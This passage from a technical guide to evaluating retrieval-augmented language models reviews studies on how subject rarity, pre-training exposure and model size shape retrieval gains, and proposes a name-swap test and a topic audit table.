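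The popularity result is weak evidence against a link with exposure, because most PopQA subjects have very few page views and a trend is hard to see over such a narrow range. The result still suggests that testers should separate facts that change from facts that don't, since retrieval systems are partly meant to supply up-to-date facts.

Marjanović and colleagues call a model "stubborn" on a question if it gives the same answer with and without the snippet, even though the snippet contains a different one. The table shows how often the models failed to give the answer in the snippet, and how many of those failures were stubborn. The last column is the difference between the two.

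| Model | Facts | Did not give the snippet's answer | Repeated the earlier answer | Gave a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Unchanging | 15% | 6% | 9% |
| | Changing | 34% | 9% | 24% |
| Mistral | Unchanging | 24% | 5% | 18% |
| | Changing | 43% | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2 | Unchanging | 32% | 7% | 25% |
| | Changing | 50% | 8% | 42% |

In every row, the models more often gave a new answer that the snippet did not support than repeated the old one. Some of these may be the old answer in different words, but the pattern is too strong to be explained by that alone. For models of this size, misreading the snippet seems to be a larger problem than repeating the old answer. Misreading may also be why facts that change over time look so resistant to correction, since an article about a footballer probably names several clubs and the model has to pick the right one.

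### Wording matters more than frequency

Exposure in pre-training should matter most when the passage contradicts something the model knows well. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the country's capital. They used 47,299 pairs of countries and false capitals. Seventeen of the models gave the memorised answer clearly more often for countries whose names are more frequent in ordinary text. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect.

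They offer two explanations. One is that Qwen3 may have learned even the rarest countries thoroughly, since its developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia. The other is that the word-frequency list used in the experiment may not match Qwen3's training data. The experiment also covers a narrow range of subjects, comparing famous ones with very famous ones, because every country is well known by PopQA's standards.

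Small changes to the prompt had larger effects. With Qwen3-14B, rewording the question to begin "Of course" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the bare false statement, all 31 models followed the false claim more often, by a median of 19 points. The effect of further training after pre-training varied between model families. The instruction-tuned Ministral models gave the memorised capital 41 points more often than their base versions, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models gave it 10 points less often than theirs.

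Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without a false statement in the context. The smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models could not name the author of any book in the test, so they appeared to trust the context only because they had no answer of their own. The same is likely to happen with rare subjects in any test of this kind.

A model's resistance to retrieved passages is a fault only when its memory is wrong or out of date. When the passage is wrong, resistance protects the model's answer, but on PopQA it was often too weak, and retrieval changed 10% of GPT-3's answers from right to wrong.

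### Copying rare words

The opposite worry is that models read rare names badly. A model given the right passage about Furset still has to produce "Askvoll", a word it may hardly ever have seen. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of copying in *Illusion or Algorithm?*. They showed a model a string of random tokens, some unrelated tokens, and then the start of the first string again, and checked whether the model produced the next token of that string. Such strings are almost certainly absent from the training data, so the model can get the answer only by copying.

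With common English words, Pythia models of at least 410 million parameters were right 98.6% to 99.9% of the time. The team then drew tokens from successive ranges of the models' vocabulary. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually add the most frequent pieces first, so a higher position in the vocabulary roughly means a rarer token. Accuracy fell as tokens got rarer, with a correlation between position and accuracy of −.76 for the model with 12 billion parameters and about −.70 for those with 1.4 and 6.9 billion. Llama models showed the same trend. The gap between common and rare tokens was widest early in training, then shrank but did not disappear.

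The experiment shows that copying depends on token frequency, but not how many answers about obscure people a model gets wrong as a result. A rare name may not contain rare tokens, because a tokenizer splits an unfamiliar name into several pieces, and each piece may be common. Random strings also lack the grammar that would indicate that a birthplace comes next.

In *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling*, Min, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested a model called NPM on more realistic questions. NPM fills a gap in a sentence by choosing a whole phrase from a collection of text, so it never has to assemble a name from pieces. They compared it with T5, an older language model that wrote its answers from passages found by BM25, and used the number of pieces in the answer as a sign of rarity. "Thessaloniki", for example, has four. On questions about recent facts, T5 did about as well as NPM when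 the answer was a single piece and worse whenever it had more. The difference was larger for translating names into languages such as Korean. NPM, with 354 million parameters, got 52.4% right, against 24.6% for a model with 13 billion parameters that read retrieved passages.

Search failures probably don't explain the gap between the systems, because NPM also chose its phrases from BM25's top three passages. But they could partly explain why both systems did worse on rare answers. The readers were also older, fairly small models trained mainly on English.

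A third experiment found no effect of word frequency. In *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite retrieved passages using as many very frequent or very rare words as possible. Alpaca-7B then answered 53.8% of questions correctly with the original passages, 50.5% to 53.0% with frequent words, and 50.2% to 51.0% with rare ones. This is a weak test. It has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. The team counted frequency in the data used to fine-tune Alpaca, which is tiny compared with its pre-training corpus. A model cannot rewrite an encyclopedia passage using only the rarest 1% of words, so it probably left most of the text unchanged.

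### Reading about subjects that do not exist

An invented subject does not appear in the pre-training data, so it tests the worst case of rarity. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory. They wrote a one-sentence context for each, then made one version with a false answer and another with an imaginary subject. For example, "Bigos is a stew" becomes "Bigos is a cake" or "Zorg is a stew".

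GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral were all nearly perfect on the imaginary subjects, only slightly worse than on the real ones. They did worse with the false answers, where GPT-3.5's score fell below 70%. So in simple text, contradicting what a model remembered did more harm than asking about something it had no memory of. This agrees with the gold-passage results on Natural Questions, where rare facts gained the most.

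Results are worse when questions need several facts. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two collections of more than 6,000 documents each. Both collections describe the same network of facts in the same sentences, but one uses real names and the other invented ones. The paper defines the knowledge advantage gap as accuracy on real names minus accuracy on invented names.

The amount by which retrieval narrows their gap equals the gain from retrieval on invented names minus the gain on real names. In some of their tests retrieval narrowed the gap, so it added more points on the invented names. But the gap never closed, so accuracy on those names stayed lower even with documents. The cause could be the search, which also has to handle the invented names, or the model's use of memory to fill in a fact that the search missed. A test with gold passages would separate the two.

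### Passages that work as reminders

Documents might also help by prompting the model to recall what it learned in pre-training. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* that a related fact can help a model recall an answer that the fact doesn't contain. If documents mostly worked this way, they would help least on rare subjects, where the model has little to recall.

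To test this, the researchers took questions that need two facts, such as the year in which the team owned by Tom Gores won the championship. They kept only questions that a model got wrong three times in a row. They then added one related fact that the model had already judged to be true, such as that Gores owns the Detroit Pistons. With this fact added, the five models correctly answered 25% to 39% of the questions from one dataset, ComplexWebQuestions, but only 3% to 6% of those from another, 2WikiMultiHopQA.

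These gains probably overstate how much the added fact helps, because the starting score is zero by construction. When the scoring accepted any of ten answers, Llama 3.1 8B got 31% of the ComplexWebQuestions right without the added fact and 56% with it. When only a single answer was scored, adding an unrelated fact about who owns a baseball club raised its score from zero to 16%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from another attempt at the question or from the format of the prompt.

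The gold-passage results also rule out reminding models of facts they have stored as the main way documents help, since a model can copy the answer when the passage states it. Gold passages helped most on rare facts, and on WiTQA even the smallest model, which can't have stored much, answered most questions correctly with them. The models that read about Zorg had nothing to recall.

The claim is more plausible for passages that don't contain the answer. Such reminders would raise accuracy after a failed search (*m* in the formula for the gain), but only on subjects the model partly knows, which would give better-known subjects a small advantage. Its size is unknown because Yan and colleagues did not sort their questions by exposure. Their results show that an ordinary search rarely returns a useful reminder. They removed each question's subject from the database and let standard methods retrieve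 related facts. On a question set called Mintaka, the same Llama model's accuracy fell from 51% without facts to between 18% and 28% with them.

### The name-swap test

A tester can measure the effect of familiarity directly by changing the names in gold passages and leaving the rest of the text alone. The test has five steps:

1. Choose questions with gold passages from a well-known bin and a rare bin, with the same mix of question types in each.
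2. Replace the subject's name, in both the passage and the question, with an invented one. Follow the rules that Gu and colleagues used: a person gets a person's name, a city gets a city's name, and related names change together, so that if Toronto becomes Metrovale, its university becomes the University of Metrovale. The new name should split into about as many tokens as the old one.
3. Search a public corpus for the invented name and replace it if it occurs. Du and colleagues dropped invented entities that appeared in their models' training data.
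4. Ask the new question without the passage. Accuracy should be close to zero, or close to guessing for questions with few possible answers. If it isn't, the question gives something away.
5. Ask both versions with their passages, using the same prompt, and compare accuracy within each bin.

The replacement needs checking by hand. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a program replaced names in the training text with placeholders so that the models would learn few facts about particular entities. It missed 10% to 13% of the names, and missed rare names more often. A passage about a rare subject is therefore more likely to keep some of its original names. The paper also notes that a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name.

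Suppose a model given the original gold passages scores 94% on well-known subjects and 91% on rare ones, and that when the names are replaced with invented ones, the scores are 88% and 90%. Familiarity then adds 6 points on the well-known subjects and 1 point on the rare ones. With invented names, the model scores 2 points higher on the rare subjects because their passages and questions are slightly easier. A tester who didn't replace the names would see only the 3-point gap in favour of well-known subjects and might conclude that the model handles rare names badly.

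Obscure real names can replace the invented ones, and they are closer to what users ask about. But the passage then makes a false claim about a real person, and the model may know something about that person. It also helps to run a separate version that changes the name in the answer instead of the subject's name. If accuracy drops only in that version, the model finds the right place in the text but has trouble writing the unfamiliar name.

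### Ignored or misread

The swap shows how many answers go wrong but not why. An unchanged answer isn't enough to show that a model ignored the passage, because it may have been right already. This also complicates exam questions, where retrieval leaves many answers unchanged. The solution is to give the model a passage with a different answer, as Marjanović and colleagues did. The replacement should be plausible, such as another town in the same country, and it should sit in a full paragraph, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that models treat bare statements differently. The answers then sort as follows:

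| Answer with the altered passage | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| The answer the passage states | The model used the passage |
| The same answer as without a passage | The model ignored the passage |
| Another name or date from the passage | The model misread the passage |
| A statement that the passage doesn't answer the question | The model declined; count these separately |
| Anything else | Unclear; read a sample |

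The second row needs a check for rare subjects, because the model's answer without a passage is often a guess. The tester should ask each question several times without a passage, and conclude that the model ignored the evidence only if it consistently gives the same answer. Otherwise, a guess repeated by chance will look like resistance to the passage.

The wording of the passage also affects the result. Basmov and colleagues found that models which followed plain statements often answered from memory when the text was hypothetical, as in "Bigos could have been a cake". Passages about plans, rumours or conditions therefore belong in a separate group.

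Comparing the same questions before and after a swap takes fewer questions than comparing two different sets. If a swap makes 5% of the answers wrong and corrects 2%, accuracy drops 3 points, with a margin of error of about ±2.3 points for 500 questions. The difference between the drops in two bins of that size has a margin of about ±3.3 points, so detecting effects as small as the slight loss that Basmov and colleagues saw on imaginary subjects would require considerably larger bins.

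## Testing rare words, exam subjects and amounts of pre-training

On single-fact questions, retrieval usually helps more with rare subjects than with well-known ones. Researchers have also tested retrieval on other tasks, such as completing texts that contain unusual words or answering physics exam questions, and have compared models with more and less pre-training overall. Some of the results seem to contradict the findings on single-fact questions, but "rare" and "gain" often mean something different in these tests.

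### Looking up the next word

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a system that looks up single tokens instead of passages. It never puts a document into the prompt, so its results don't depend on how well a model reads. They called it a nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. It works in four steps:

1. Run an ordinary language model, the base model, over a collection of text. At every position, store the vector that the model computes from the preceding words, together with the token that comes next. These pairs form the datastore.
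2. To predict the next token of a new text, compute the same kind of vector and find the *k* stored vectors closest to it.
3. Give each of these neighbours a weight that shrinks with distance, and add up the weights for each next token. Scaled to a total of 1, these sums are the probabilities p_kNN. A token that none of the neighbours has gets zero.
4. Mix these with the base model's own probabilities, p_LM:

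p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM

Here λ is the share given to the neighbours, usually 0.25. The lookup raises the probability of the right token exactly when p_kNN is higher than p_LM.

The usual measure of success is perplexity, which falls as a model gives the right tokens higher probabilities. A model with a perplexity of 16 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the lookup lowered perplexity by 2.9 points, to 15.79, although the datastore held only text the base model had already trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues judged from examples that the method helped particularly with rare patterns, such as facts.

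Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, sorted tokens by frequency and found that retrieval helped less with rare tokens than with common ones. Their base model was GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and it retrieved from a datastore of 117 million tokens of Wikipedia, which GPT-2's developers had left out of its pre-training. They also re-split WikiText-103 so that the test articles contained many phrases that occur only once. On this test, retrieval lowered perplexity by 9%, from 17.30 to 15.68. On the standard test, which has fewer rare words, it lowered perplexity by 25%.

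For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbours gave the right token a lower probability on average than the base model did. The difference was largest below 1,000 occurrences. Sorting the tokens by their frequency in a replica of GPT-2's pre-training corpus gave the same pattern. The table shows four of the tokens, and the last column is calculated from the formula with λ = 0.25.

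| Token | Occurrences in the datastore | Base model | Neighbours | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| song | 67,141 | .421 | .525 | .447 |
| recommendation | 966 | .309 | .016 | .236 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | .320 | .029 | .247 |
| intoxicated | 5 | .518 | .137 | .423 |

A threshold of 100,000 occurrences is high. In a datastore of 117 million tokens, at most 1,167 of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary can occur that often. By this standard, almost every name and most ordinary nouns are rare. Perplexity still improves overall because the few very common tokens make up much of any text.

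The result concerns average probabilities, but perplexity depends on the average of their logarithms. If the neighbours give the right token no probability, the mixed probability falls to three quarters of the base model's. But if the base model gave the right token 0.1% and the neighbours give it 50%, the mixture gives it 12.6%. On the logarithmic scale, that gain makes up for about 17 such misses. The lookup could therefore lower the average probability of rare tokens and still improve perplexity on them. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that the two averages can differ, though they expect similar trends.

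### Why the lookup fails on rare words

The immediate cause is that the search doesn't find the word. When the search retrieved 1,024 neighbours, the right token was nearly always among them if it occurred at least 100,000 times in the datastore, but less than half the time if it occurred fewer than ten times. With 16 neighbours, the right token was among them less than half the time if it occurred fewer than 10,000 times.

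Retrieving more neighbours raises the hit rate but also brings in more wrong tokens. "Intoxicated" occurs five times in the datastore, so even a perfect search would return it only five times among 1,024 neighbours, and those five would need to be much closer than the rest to give it a high probability. Nishida and colleagues found that the base model did better on rare tokens at every number of neighbours they tried.

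The layout of the datastore partly explains the low hit rate. The stored vectors for a rare token are more scattered than those for a common one, with vectors for other tokens in between. For most tokens that occur fewer than ten times, the nearest stored vector belongs to a different token.

Compression also contributes, though probably only a little. To save space, the system compresses each vector of 1,600 numbers into 64 bytes, which distorts the vectors of rare tokens more than those of common ones. The correlation between this distortion and the gain from the lookup was only −.20.

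Dense retrievers have a similar problem with rare names, but a kNN-LM has no equivalent of BM25, which could find "FreeBSD" by its spelling. A kNN-LM also has to predict the rare word, whereas a user who asks about Arve Furset has already typed his name. Results on kNN-LMs are therefore a poor guide to how a system that searches for passages will answer questions about rare subjects.

### Whether a model understands a rare word

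*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small language models had learned the meanings of rare words. It used eight kinds of model, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million, and counted how often each word appeared in the training text, so exposure is known exactly. For each test item, Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, wrote two sentences, each containing one of two equally rare words. Swapping the words made both sentences wrong, as in "The boat is sleeping on the mat". A model passes if it gives the correct sentences higher probabilities, so guessing scores 50%.

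Accuracy was about 30 points lower for words the model had seen once than for words it had seen more than 512 times. Adding a sentence from the training corpus that contained the rare word before each test sentence raised accuracy by about 5 points on average for words seen one to seven times, though the effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 13, depending on the model. For more frequent words, the extra sentence lowered accuracy.

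Five points is a small gain given that these conditions are unusually favourable to retrieval. The researchers looked up each word by its exact spelling, so the search could not fail. They also kept a question only if Llama could solve it after reading one training sentence with the word, so a helpful sentence always existed. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the models, with only about 125 million parameters, have a limited ability to learn a word from one example in the prompt.

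### Grammar with rare words

The extra sentence also lowered accuracy on the grammar tests in *LongTail-Swap*, whether the words were rare or common. But Liu and Kim (2026) found in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* that a kNN-LM helps with grammar when the words are rare.

Their tests are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The lynxes near the road are asleep" and the same sentence with "is". The model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. They sorted the pairs by the average frequency of their content words, counting averages above 10,000 occurrences as common and below 1,000 as rare. The table shows accuracy for GPT2-XL with 16 neighbours.

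| Type of sentence | Words | Base model | With lookup | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Common | 96% | 95% | −1 | −25% |
| | Rare | 71% | 83% | +12 | 41% |
| Questions with "who", "what" etc. | Common | 93% | 93% | 0 | 0% |
| | Rare | 69% | 74% | +5 | 16% |
| Relative clauses | Common | 89% | 95% | +6 | 55% |
| | Rare | 41% | 70% | +29 | 49% |

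Across all three types, the lookup raised accuracy by about 15 points for rare words and 2 for common ones. A smaller model trained on 50 million words of the kind children hear gained 14 points on rare words and lost 1 on common ones. Even with the lookup, accuracy was lower on rare words than on common ones in every case. On relative clauses, the lookup removed a slightly larger share of errors for common words than for rare ones, although it added far fewer points for common words.

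Liu and Kim found that the gain depended mainly on sentence structure. For rare words, retrieved text with the same structure as the test sentence helped even when they picked it at random, and helped more than similar text with a different structure. Searching by meaning alone helped little and often lowered accuracy.

This probably explains why their result differs from that of Nishida and colleagues. To predict "FreeBSD", the lookup has to find "FreeBSD", but to choose between "are" and "is" after "The lynxes near the road", it only needs to find other sentences with plural subjects, which are common even though "lynxes" is rare. This difference could also explain the losses in *LongTail-Swap*, where the added sentence contained the right word but not necessarily the right structure.

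A tester should therefore check what information the system has to find. If a question about a rare subject depends on general knowledge, such as how a tax rule applies to an obscure trade, documents about the general rule may be enough to answer it. Counting how often the trade appears in the pre-training corpus would then overstate how hard the search is.

### Retrieval on exam subjects

Exam questions depend even less on finding one rare name. The standard test is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in subjects from virology to philosophy, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, then let them search the collections they had trained on, which include web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and mathematics texts.

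They measured the gain from retrieval by how much more training compute a model would need to do equally well without documents. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the closed-book results, with accuracy rising from 25% as training compute grows. The smallest model used 5.64 × 10²¹ operations in training and scored 48.7% without documents and 60.6% with them. The curve implies that a model would need 2.98 × 10²² operations to reach 60.6% without documents, so retrieval helped as much as using 5.3 times the training compute. The table shows all five models, with points gained and errors removed calculated from the unrounded accuracies.

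| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Closed-book accuracy | With retrieval | Points gained | Errors removed | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 147 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 23% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 | 252 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 | 23% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 | 503 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 23% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 | 786 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 23% | 4.2 times |
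| 77.8 | 1,573 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 | 23% | 2.9 times |

The average of the last column is 4.9, which is why Fang and colleagues describe retrieval as worth about five times the training compute. They conclude that its effect weakens as models grow, and the last column and the points gained support that. But retrieval removed 23% of errors at every size, so by that measure it helped the best-trained model as much as the least-trained one. The 2.9 is also the least certain figure, because matching what the largest model scored with retrieval would take more compute than any of the five models used, so the curve had to be extended beyond the data.

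Accuracy on MMLU was nearly the same when the models retrieved from a random part of the data about as large as the part each had trained on. So most of the gain probably came from material the models had already seen or could have learned from similar text.

Copies of the test questions in the datastore don't explain the gain either. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions in these common training collections. When they removed every document that shared 16 consecutive tokens with a question, accuracy hardly changed.

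### Differences between subjects

On average, retrieval helped as much as multiplying the training compute by 6.2 in science and mathematics, 3.5 in the social sciences, 2.5 in the humanities and 9.3 in the remaining subjects, which include medicine and business. At the largest size, the figures ranged from 1.6 for the humanities to 6.5 for the remaining subjects.

Fang and colleagues had expected retrieval to help most with recalling facts, so they were surprised that it helped more in science than in the humanities. They suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in pre-training, and that a longer prompt may give the model more room to process the question. The measure may also contribute to the difference, because where accuracy rises slowly with more training, even a small gain in accuracy corresponds to a lot of compute.

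They then ranked the subjects by points gained for the smallest model. The top ten were:

| Subject | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Medical genetics | 21.1 |
| Miscellaneous | 19.2 |
| World religions | 18.5 |
| Philosophy | 17.9 |
| US foreign policy | 17.7 |
| International law | 17.0 |
| High school physics | 16.9 |
| Virology | 16.9 |
| College physics | 16.8 |
| College medicine | 16.6 |

The list mixes subjects that require recall with subjects that require reasoning, as do the lists for other model sizes. Fang and colleagues found no strong link between the type of subject and the gain. The order within the list also means little, because the whole list spans 4.5 points and each gain has a margin of error of about ±10 points. The margin is this wide because many MMLU subjects have only slightly more than 100 questions.

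They didn't count how often each subject appears in the pre-training data, so the list is only weak evidence about exposure. US foreign policy is probably a much more common topic on the web than medical genetics, yet both are in the top ten. A proper test would need exposure counts for each question, because a subject such as "college medicine" contains both very common and very rare facts.

Increasing the model's size from 6.4 to 12.6 billion parameters changed 39.7% of the MMLU answers, while adding retrieval changed 28.1%. The researchers infer that where retrieval doesn't help, the model tends to ignore the retrieved passages, although many of the unchanged answers were already right.

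### Exams compared with obscure facts

In the same paper, retrieval produced a much larger gain on SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one correct answer each, mostly about obscure facts. Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, answered 1.5% of the questions correctly without documents and 74.0% with documents. On MMLU, the same search raised the model's accuracy from 71.6% to 77.7%. Retrieval removed almost three quarters of the errors on SimpleQA and about a fifth on MMLU.

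SimpleQA suits retrieval for the same reasons as PopQA, and Wikipedia contains more than 70% of the answers, but accuracy depended on the copy of Wikipedia used. It was 55.4% with a widely used copy from November 2023. It rose to 69.0% when Fang and colleagues extracted the text again from newer pages, keeping tables, lists and information boxes that the usual copies often lose. A tester who finds facts missing from a datastore should check whether they were lost during extraction.

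Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *RAG in the Wild*, found the same contrast with models they hadn't trained themselves. They used a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens from ten kinds of source, including Wikipedia, books, code and medical papers. The table shows the points gained on MMLU by five of their seven models, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Model | Science and mathematics | Social sciences | Humanities | Other |
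|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +8.9 | +10.0 | +3.4 | +8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.1 | +10.4 | +3.8 | +12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +2.2 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | +1.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

The small Llama models gained from retrieval in every group, while GPT-4o gained almost nothing in any. The larger models still benefited on SimpleQA. Current models answer far more exam questions from memory than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so retrieval probably helps them even less on MMLU.

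Retrieval raised accuracy least in the humanities for both Llama models, although their closed-book accuracy there was low (44.4% and 49.2%). Low closed-book accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain. Many questions in MMLU's humanities group describe a legal case or a moral situation and ask for a judgment, and a retrieved passage rarely states the answer.

Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B. Without retrieval, its accuracy in science and mathematics was 47.2% for Xu and colleagues and 67.3% for Fang and colleagues. Fang's figure is probably higher because the team had the model reason step by step before answering. Retrieval added about 6 points in these subjects in both studies, but in the social sciences it added 10.4 points for Xu's team and 6.8 for Fang's. The prompt and the search can therefore change which subjects appear to gain most, so a tester should keep both the same throughout.

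Comparing multiple-choice scores with scores on open questions also requires correcting for guessing. A model that scores 40% with four options may know only 20% of the answers and guess the rest, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40. Lucky guesses raise scores most on rare subjects, so uncorrected scores understate the gap between rare and well-known subjects.

### More and less pre-training

In all these comparisons, models differ in many ways besides the amount of training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* controls for this better. The team trained six sizes of one model design, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They tested the models at various stages with datastores of up to 20 billion tokens. For their main analysis, they measured the perplexity of the correct answer, written *L*, and fitted this formula:

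*L* = *A*·*N*^−α + *B*·*D*^−β + *L*₀ − *C*·*N*^−δ·(*D*/10*N*)^−ζ·log(1 + *η*·*R*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of pre-training tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the datastore, all in billions. The other letters are constants fitted for each test. The first three terms give the perplexity without retrieval, which falls towards *L*₀ as the model and its training data grow. The last term is the gain from retrieval.

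Smaller models gain more if the exponent δ is positive, and models with fewer training tokens per parameter gain more if the exponent ζ is positive. On Natural Questions, the fit gave δ = 0.60 and ζ = 0.26. Giving a model ten times as much pre-training would multiply its gain by 10^−0.26, or about 0.55. A model ten times larger, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, would get a quarter of the gain. On SimpleQA, the corresponding figures are 0.41 and 0.15.

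Both exponents were positive on seven of nine tests. The formula predicted results left out of the fit with an average error of 6.3%, but the error rose to 33% when the team left out all of the smallest model's results and predicted them from the other models.

Small datastores gave most of the gain, even though half a billion or so tokens of random web text can hardly contain the answers to many SimpleQA questions. With one datastore token per model parameter, retrieval typically achieved 91% of the largest gain the team observed. A small datastore still isn't enough for rare subjects. The team averaged over mostly general questions, for which any passage on the right topic may help a little. Answering a question about Arve Furset requires one particular passage, which a small random sample of the web, like Pandey's small sample of Wikipedia, almost certainly doesn't contain.

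### Documents the model has already seen

The team also compared datastores built from new text with ones built from the model's own pre-training data. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the pre-training data gave 72% to 92% of the gain that new text gave. The advantage of new text was largest when the model had received little pre-training, and it generally shrank towards zero as training continued.

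This agrees with Fang's result on MMLU and with the original kNN-LM results, where the datastore was the model's own training text. A model evidently retains only part of the text it was trained on, so retrieving that text again helps. Retrieval can therefore help with facts that were in the pre-training corpus. It may help nearly as much with a fact that appeared in a few documents as with one that appeared in none.

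If a model's pre-training corpus is public, any documents in it on a rare subject are worth adding to the datastore, even though the model trained on them.

### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

The formula's first result is that retrieval raises the likelihood of the correct answer more in smaller and less-trained models. The result reversed when the team fitted the same formula to accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests. Both exponents were negative on all six, so accuracy rose more in larger models and those with more pre-training. Ten times as much pre-training multiplied the gain by between 3 and 8, depending on the test. The likelihood of the correct answer had shown the opposite pattern on five of the six tests.

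An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a passage raises a weak model's probability of giving the correct answer from 1% to 4%, and its probability of giving the best wrong answer from 3% to 9%. The correct answer is now four times as likely, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A stronger model starts with 20% on the correct answer and 22% on a wrong one. The passage raises the correct answer to 26% and leaves the wrong one at 22%, so the model now chooses correctly, although the probability of the correct answer rose by less than a third.

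In the example, the weak model picks up the passage's topic, so all the options on that topic become more likely, while the stronger model identifies which option the passage supports. The team located the reversal at this step of telling the options apart. It already appeared in the correct answer's probability relative to the other options, before the model picked one.

The accuracy results come from tests of school science and common sense, because on Natural Questions and SimpleQA these small models' accuracy barely changed and the team couldn't fit the formula to it. So the reversal doesn't contradict the larger gains on rare subjects in PopQA and similar tests. The largest model also had only 3 billion parameters. In the studies by Fang's and Xu's teams, whose models are mostly at least that large, retrieval generally added fewer points on MMLU as models improved. Together, the results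 suggest that the gain in accuracy first rises as models learn to use a passage, then falls as they answer more questions without one, but nobody has shown both the rise and the fall on a single test.

Accuracy is usually the better measure for a tester, since users see the answer and not its probability. Likelihood is useful when a model gets nearly every question in a bin wrong, because it can show whether the retrieved documents make the right answer more probable. But higher likelihood on rare subjects isn't evidence that users will get more right answers on them.

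### Total pre-training is not exposure to a topic

The accuracy results suggest that documents help less-trained models less, but they don't show that documents help less on rare topics. More pre-training raises closed-book accuracy and also makes a model better at reading. A well-trained model asked about an obscure musician can recall little about him but can read a passage about him well. None of the small, lightly trained models combines poor recall with good reading.

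*LongTail-Swap* provides direct evidence that the amount of pre-training has an effect separate from how often a model has seen a word. Models trained on 100 million words did better on rare words than models trained on 10 million, even when both had seen those words equally often, because the extra text taught them more about the language around those words.

Separating the two effects needs a model whose developers publish both the training data and copies saved during training, as the OLMo developers do. Suppose the training order was random. When the model is a tenth of the way through, a fact that has 1,000 matching documents in the full corpus will have appeared in about 100 of them. A tester can compare three groups:

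| Copy of the model | Documents with the fact in the full corpus | Documents seen so far |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the way through | 1,000 | about 100 |
| Fully trained | 100 | 100 |
| Fully trained | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first two groups have the same exposure but differ tenfold in total pre-training, while the last two have the same total but differ tenfold in exposure. The tester asks each question closed-book, with gold passages, and with a real search, and balances the question types across the groups. If the gain from retrieval differs between the first two groups, total pre-training matters in its own right, and the gold-passage results show whether better reading is the reason. Only the difference in gain between the last two groups shows whether retrieval helps less on rare topics.

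## Comparing topics, social groups and languages

A team running a live system usually has to report on whole topics, groups of people or languages. It can do this by presenting the measurements already described side by side.

### The audit table

The figures below are made up. They describe a system that answered 300 questions on each of five topics. Exposure is the median number of pre-training documents that contain both a question's subject and its answer.

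| Topic | Exposure | Closed-book accuracy | Hit rate | Accuracy with retrieval (95% interval) | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 12,000 | 76% | 84% | 87% (83–90) | 11 |
| World history | 5,000 | 70% | 86% | 86% (82–89) | 16 |
| Tropical diseases | 900 | 58% | 74% | 77% (72–81) | 19 |
| Norwegian jazz | 20 | 14% | 66% | 62% (56–67) | 48 |
| Local by-laws | 35 | 20% | 31% | 34% (29–40) | 14 |

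Without documents, accuracy on the best and worst topics differs by 62 percentage points. Retrieval narrows the gap to 53 points and changes the worst topic from jazz to by-laws, so closed-book accuracy alone doesn't identify the topic that is weakest with retrieval. Both topics are rare, but retrieval raises accuracy by 48 points on jazz and only 14 on by-laws, because the search finds the answer two times out of three for jazz and less than one time out of three for by-laws. Retrieval removes 56% of the errors on jazz and 18% of those on by-laws.

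The intervals are Wilson intervals, which *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, also uses for accuracy. They are more reliable than the usual formula when groups are small or accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets none of 20 questions right, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

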